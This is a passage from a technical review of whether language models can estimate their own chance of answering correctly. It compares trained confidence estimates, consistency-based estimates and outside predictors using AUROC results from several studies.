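If only half of the consistent answers in a new subject were right, the same estimates would have an AUROC of just 0.63, lower than before, and would be 0.15 too high on average. They would still track the model's consistency as well as before, but consistency would predict success less well. If consistent answers were right more often than in training, the estimates would be too low. This might explain some of the low estimates that Kadavath and colleagues saw on new tasks, though they didn't compare the estimates with consistency.

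Consistency also predicts correctness well on Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems, where the rule based on agreement among three answers nearly matched reinforcement learning for the 4B model. A model that had learned only to predict its own consistency could therefore score almost as high. This wouldn't show in the solve-or-delegate label, because five different wrong answers and the same wrong answer five times are both labelled "delegate".

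The training methods differ too, so the models may really have learned different things. Yang's models write an analysis before deciding, while Yax's produce a number directly from their activations. A model that writes about a problem first could notice a mistake it would miss if it gave an estimate immediately.

Researchers could test whether a model detects its confident errors by measuring the AUROC of its estimates on only the questions it answers the same way every time. An estimator that tracks only consistency would score about 0.5, while one that detects confident errors would score higher. Repeating the test in a new subject would show whether that ability transfers. The transfer scores from Kadavath and colleagues and Yang and colleagues combine confident errors with all the others, so they don't show whether the ability to detect confident errors transfers.

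### Larger models and longer tasks

Yax and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. It is unclear whether larger models would show the same split between success rate and consistency. *CALIBER* (2026) provides some evidence on transfer at a larger scale. After training on mathematics, its 7B and 30B models had lower calibration errors than the strongest single-estimate alternative on both TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But a well-calibrated model can still miss every confident error, as the example of the 200 questions shows.

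A more capable model's consistent answers are right more often, so consistency is a better guide overall. The larger models that Tan and colleagues tested made fewer errors that varied between answers, but no fewer errors that they repeated consistently. A consistency-based estimate may therefore miss a larger share of a more capable model's errors.

With free-text answers, researchers would have to group different wordings of the same answer before measuring consistency. Without answer options, a random guess would almost never be right, so a consistency-based estimate could fall much lower than 25%. The estimate would still be too high when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

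*Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) reports the closest test on agents. Its confidence estimator was trained on records of a model answering TriviaQA questions, then tested on records of agents answering questions from three other datasets. It had a higher AUROC and a lower Brier score than the alternatives on all three. However, the method adapts the estimator during testing, so the results don't show how well a fixed estimator transfers.

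None of these papers tests a trained estimate on long tasks such as repairing software, where prompted estimates were much too high. Graded attempts at such tasks are expensive, so a developer would have fewer training examples similar to any new task. An agent could also make confident errors on these tasks, for instance by misreading a bug report in the same way on every attempt.

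## Whether the model learns about itself or about the questions

A model can learn to estimate its success rate accurately without learning anything specific to itself. Questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others, so the model could do well just by recognising hard questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. A predictor that can only tell easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.90 for both models, even though it has no information about what either of them knows.

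Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a high P(IK) estimate might mean only that the question looks easy. Another model could make the same judgement.

### Predictions from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer a factual question correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of sBERT, a model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can store few facts. The classifier learned from a record of Llama's results but had no access to Llama's activations or answers. Its AUROC was 0.67 on the Mintaka question set, 0.70 on HotpotQA and 0.83 on ParaRel.

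Llama's accuracy on ParaRel varied widely by topic, so a predictor could predict many results just by recognising the topic. In other datasets, some questions have only two possible answers, which makes them easier to guess. Some reference answers are also faulty. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he was also a mathematician, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. A predictor can learn that answers to such questions are often marked wrong without learning anything about what Llama knows.

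A classifier that read Llama's own activations had an AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel, only 0.06 higher than the question-only classifier. When Seo and colleagues used different topics for training and testing, the question-only score fell to 0.58 and the activation-based score to 0.70. The gap doubled to about 0.13, so the activations contained useful information beyond the topic. On a dataset that requires longer explanations, however, using different topics reduced the gap from 0.15 to 0.07.

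The researchers treat this lead as a measure of self-awareness, but Llama also captures the meaning of questions much better than sBERT does. Llama's activations may contain more information about general difficulty, such as how obscure a person is. Separating this from self-knowledge requires an outside predictor about as capable as the model itself.

### Two models trained on the same record

In a fairer test, researchers record one model's results, train that model and an equally capable one to predict them, and then test both models' predictions on new questions. If the first model predicts its own results better than the other does, it probably has information that the other lacks. If they do equally well, the questions and the recorded results seem to be enough to make the predictions.

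A model needs training on its own results to learn that it is good at geography and bad at chemistry, but any other model could learn this about it from the same results.

The test should also have each model predict both its own record and the other's, because one model may be the better predictor of both. Suppose model B is better than model A by d on any record, and each model gains s when it predicts itself. B's lead on B's record is then s + d, and A's lead on A's record is s − d. The average of the two leads is s, the advantage of self-prediction.

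Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own TriviaQA results, then looked at the test questions that only one of them got right.

| Test questions | Average estimate from A | Average estimate from B |
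|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates to the questions it got right. If both had learned the same general measure of difficulty, they would have given higher estimates to the same group of questions. But the difference was only about six percentage points, and each model could have learned which topics it was strong in from its own record.

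The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's record. Both models predicted A's results with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's results, B had an AUROC of 0.872 and A had 0.846. The average advantage of self-prediction was thus about 0.013. This could mean that both models had this advantage and B was also the better predictor overall by the same amount, or that only B had an advantage in predicting itself.

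### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a much larger advantage when models predicted what they would do rather than whether they would be right. In one task, the model sees the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and must give the second character of the country it would write next. If it would write "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Another task asks whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

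Before fine-tuning, the models showed little ability to predict their own behaviour, doing about as well as always guessing the most common response. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on different datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues also trained each model to predict another model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable and was trained on the same number and mix of examples. When the researchers changed a trained model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions changed accordingly. The method failed for long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't improve performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same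 model.

One possible explanation is that the model internally works out what it would write and then reports a property of it. This would let it predict its behaviour, but not whether its answer is correct. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia could predict that its answer will start with S. But to predict that the answer will be wrong, it would need evidence against Sydney, and with that evidence it would probably answer differently. Working out its answer in advance could still help a model estimate how consistent its answers would be, which fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained estimates often follow consistency in new subjects.

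### Predicting correctness across models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the cross-model test on correctness and found little or no self-knowledge. Models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and a judge model graded the responses against the reference answers. The researchers used LoRA to train predictors on about 10,000 of these results and tested them on about 3,500 others. Some predictors received only the question, and others received the response as well.

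The table combines these results with those for the two 12-billion-parameter models. Each lead is the named model's AUROC for predicting its own results minus the other model's AUROC for predicting those same results.

| Models and questions | Response shown | First model's lead on its own results | Second model's lead on its own results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, TriviaQA | No | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
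| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | No | −0.017 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, MMLU | No | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Yes | 0.001 | −0.029 | −0.014 |

Without the response, Llama predicted both its own results and Qwen2.5's better than Qwen2.5 did. Qwen3 also did better than Qwen2.5 on both records. Llama and Qwen3 therefore led on their own results mostly because they were better predictors in general. With 3,500 test questions, an AUROC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the averages of 0.004 and 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

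When the predictors could see the response, Qwen2.5 was better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5's greater knowledge, since it answered 72% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 66%. A predictor that sees a response can check it against what it knows, which makes the task more like grading. For a Qwen3-8B predictor of Llama's results, AUROC was 0.735 with the question alone, 0.810 with the letter of the chosen option and 0.857 with the full response.

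The researchers also trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the results of eight models. With the responses visible, its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for eight predictors each trained on one model's results. On Qwen3-8B's own answers, its AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on those answers. It also outperformed a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's results when both were tested on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight models.

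The shared predictor had eight times as many examples as each separate one, so the comparison doesn't test self-knowledge with equal amounts of training data. Records from other models did help, even without the responses, raising AUROC from 0.735 to 0.781 for predictions of Llama's results. Some of what a predictor learns about one model's chances of success must therefore apply to other models.

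Xiao and colleagues also point out that a model may be unable to detect the settings it runs under. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode switched its answers between right and wrong on 15.2% of MMLU questions. Compressing Llama's weights to four bits each switched its answers on 20.0%. Some of these switches would occur by chance between any two attempts, but the settings also affect the success rate. An outside predictor can use a record made under the new settings.

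### Questions on which models disagree

Models could have self-knowledge that these tests fail to detect. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a signal that Gemma can recall an answer. This signal would also help predict Llama's success, because Llama can usually recall the same answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this overlap in what models can recall makes outside predictors look as good as self-prediction.

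The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's at the end of the question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations were consistently better predictors only for Gemma, and only on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' results, so they may represent the questions better.

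The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On three sets of factual questions, probes using a model's own activations beat the best probes using another model's activations, even when the other models included the larger Qwen3-32B. The leads ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. On MATH, a set of competition problems, probes using the model's own activations did slightly worse than the best alternative.

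The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones. This would make sense if the deeper layers reflect whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any capable model can recognise.

The advantage is real but small, and the predictions on these questions were poor. Ashuach and colleagues report that Llama's lead on TriviaQA was 0.018, or 3.5% of the distance between the best outside AUROC and a perfect score of 1. This implies an AUROC of about 0.49 for the outside probe and 0.50 for Llama's own, no better than guessing. The same calculation gives about 0.50 to 0.57 for self-prediction across the nine factual comparisons. These figures are averages over all layers, but the best layers reached only about 0.53 to 0.59.

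Selecting questions that only one model answers correctly also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. If Gemma can recall an answer and Llama can't, a probe that relies on Gemma's signal will wrongly predict that Llama succeeds. The selection is therefore useful for detecting signals specific to one model. But a user can't select these questions in advance, because that requires grading both models' answers. On the full set of questions, the disadvantage mostly disappears.

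### Controlling for another model's success

Yang and colleagues report more favourable evidence for models they trained to either solve a problem or delegate it. They compared the decisions of four trained Qwen3 models on 722 programming problems with each model's success rate over 32 attempts. They also measured the success rate of an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as a proxy for general difficulty.

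A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. If r is the ordinary correlation between each pair, the partial correlation of x and y, controlling for z, is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

The partial correlation between a model's delegation decisions and its own success rate, controlling for OLMoE's, ranged from 0.224 to 0.322. The partial correlation between the decisions and OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the model's own, was only 0.042 to 0.093. The decisions also had a macro-F1 about 0.05 to 0.06 higher than that of a rule that delegated the same number of problems but chose those on which OLMoE did worst.

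These results rule out that the Qwen3 models learned only what makes a problem hard for OLMoE. But OLMoE is probably much weaker at programming, since it uses only about a billion of its seven billion weights for each token. If it fails nearly all the harder problems, its results will be nearly the same for problems that Qwen3 sometimes solves and problems that Qwen3 never solves. The analysis would then count some knowledge of general difficulty as self-knowledge.

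A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the decisions reflect only general difficulty, and easiness has a correlation of 0.4 with decisions to solve, 0.9 with Qwen3's success rate and 0.5 with OLMoE's. If nothing else connects them, multiplying these correlations gives 0.36 between decisions and Qwen3's success rate, 0.20 between decisions and OLMoE's, and 0.45 between the two success rates. After controlling for the other model's success rate, the decisions' correlation is 0.31 with Qwen3's success rate and 0.05 with OLMoE's. Both are within the ranges that Yang and colleagues found, although the decisions in this example involve no self-knowledge.

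The researchers also applied decisions from a model trained to assess Qwen3-8B to the weaker Qwen3-1.7B. This made the share of problems chosen for solving 11 percentage points too high, compared with 0.3 points when Qwen3-1.7B made its own decisions. This shows that training taught each model roughly how often it succeeds, but another model could learn that from the same record of results. A stronger test would train an equally capable outside model on Qwen3's results and compare the two models' decisions.

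### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the models had to predict different things. A model has direct access to the computation that produces its behaviour, but correctness also depends on facts about the world. Binder's large advantage is therefore compatible with Xiao's near-zero one. Showing the response further favours an outside predictor, since a more knowledgeable model can find mistakes that the answering model can't.

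The type of question may explain some of the remaining difference. The small advantages for self-prediction appeared on trivia and other factual questions, where models differ in which facts they have stored. MMLU combines factual recall with reasoning, so the advantage could be smaller there.

Similarity between models should also matter, because a similar outside model should be a better substitute and leave a smaller advantage for self-prediction. Yet Kadavath's two models shared an architecture and some training data, and their average advantage was the largest in the cross-model table. The experiments compared few pairs of models and found small differences, so similarity could still have an effect that they didn't detect.

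### Trusting the model or an outside predictor

A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs an accurate probability, whether or not it comes from self-knowledge. Xiao's shared predictor judged Llama 3 70B's MMLU answers with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained P(True). When wrong answers were limited to 5%, coverage (the share of questions answered) was 30% higher with the shared predictor than with Llama's own confidence.

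A model's estimate of its own success rate therefore deserves no extra trust just because the model produced it. Users should compare it with other predictors on graded questions and rely on whichever does best. An outside predictor can contain more knowledge than the answering model, but it requires running a second model. The model's own estimate may take less compute, and on factual questions it may contain a little information that an outside predictor lacks. A developer could train a simple classifier on both estimates to see whether combining them helps.

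Self-knowledge would be most valuable in subjects that the record doesn't cover. An outside predictor that has learned which topics a model is good at has little information about a new topic, as the fall in sBERT's score on ParaRel shows. A predictor that can see the answers may do better. After training on MMLU, Xiao's shared predictor ranked Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 compared with 0.895. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023, but rescaling with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced it to 0.031.

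A predictor that sees each answer could check it against its own knowledge, which is impossible when the estimate has to come first. The cross-model tests that withheld the answers mostly used questions similar to those in training, where a record of past results is most informative. Repeating these tests on new subjects would show whether a model predicts its own success better than another model does when that record is less useful.
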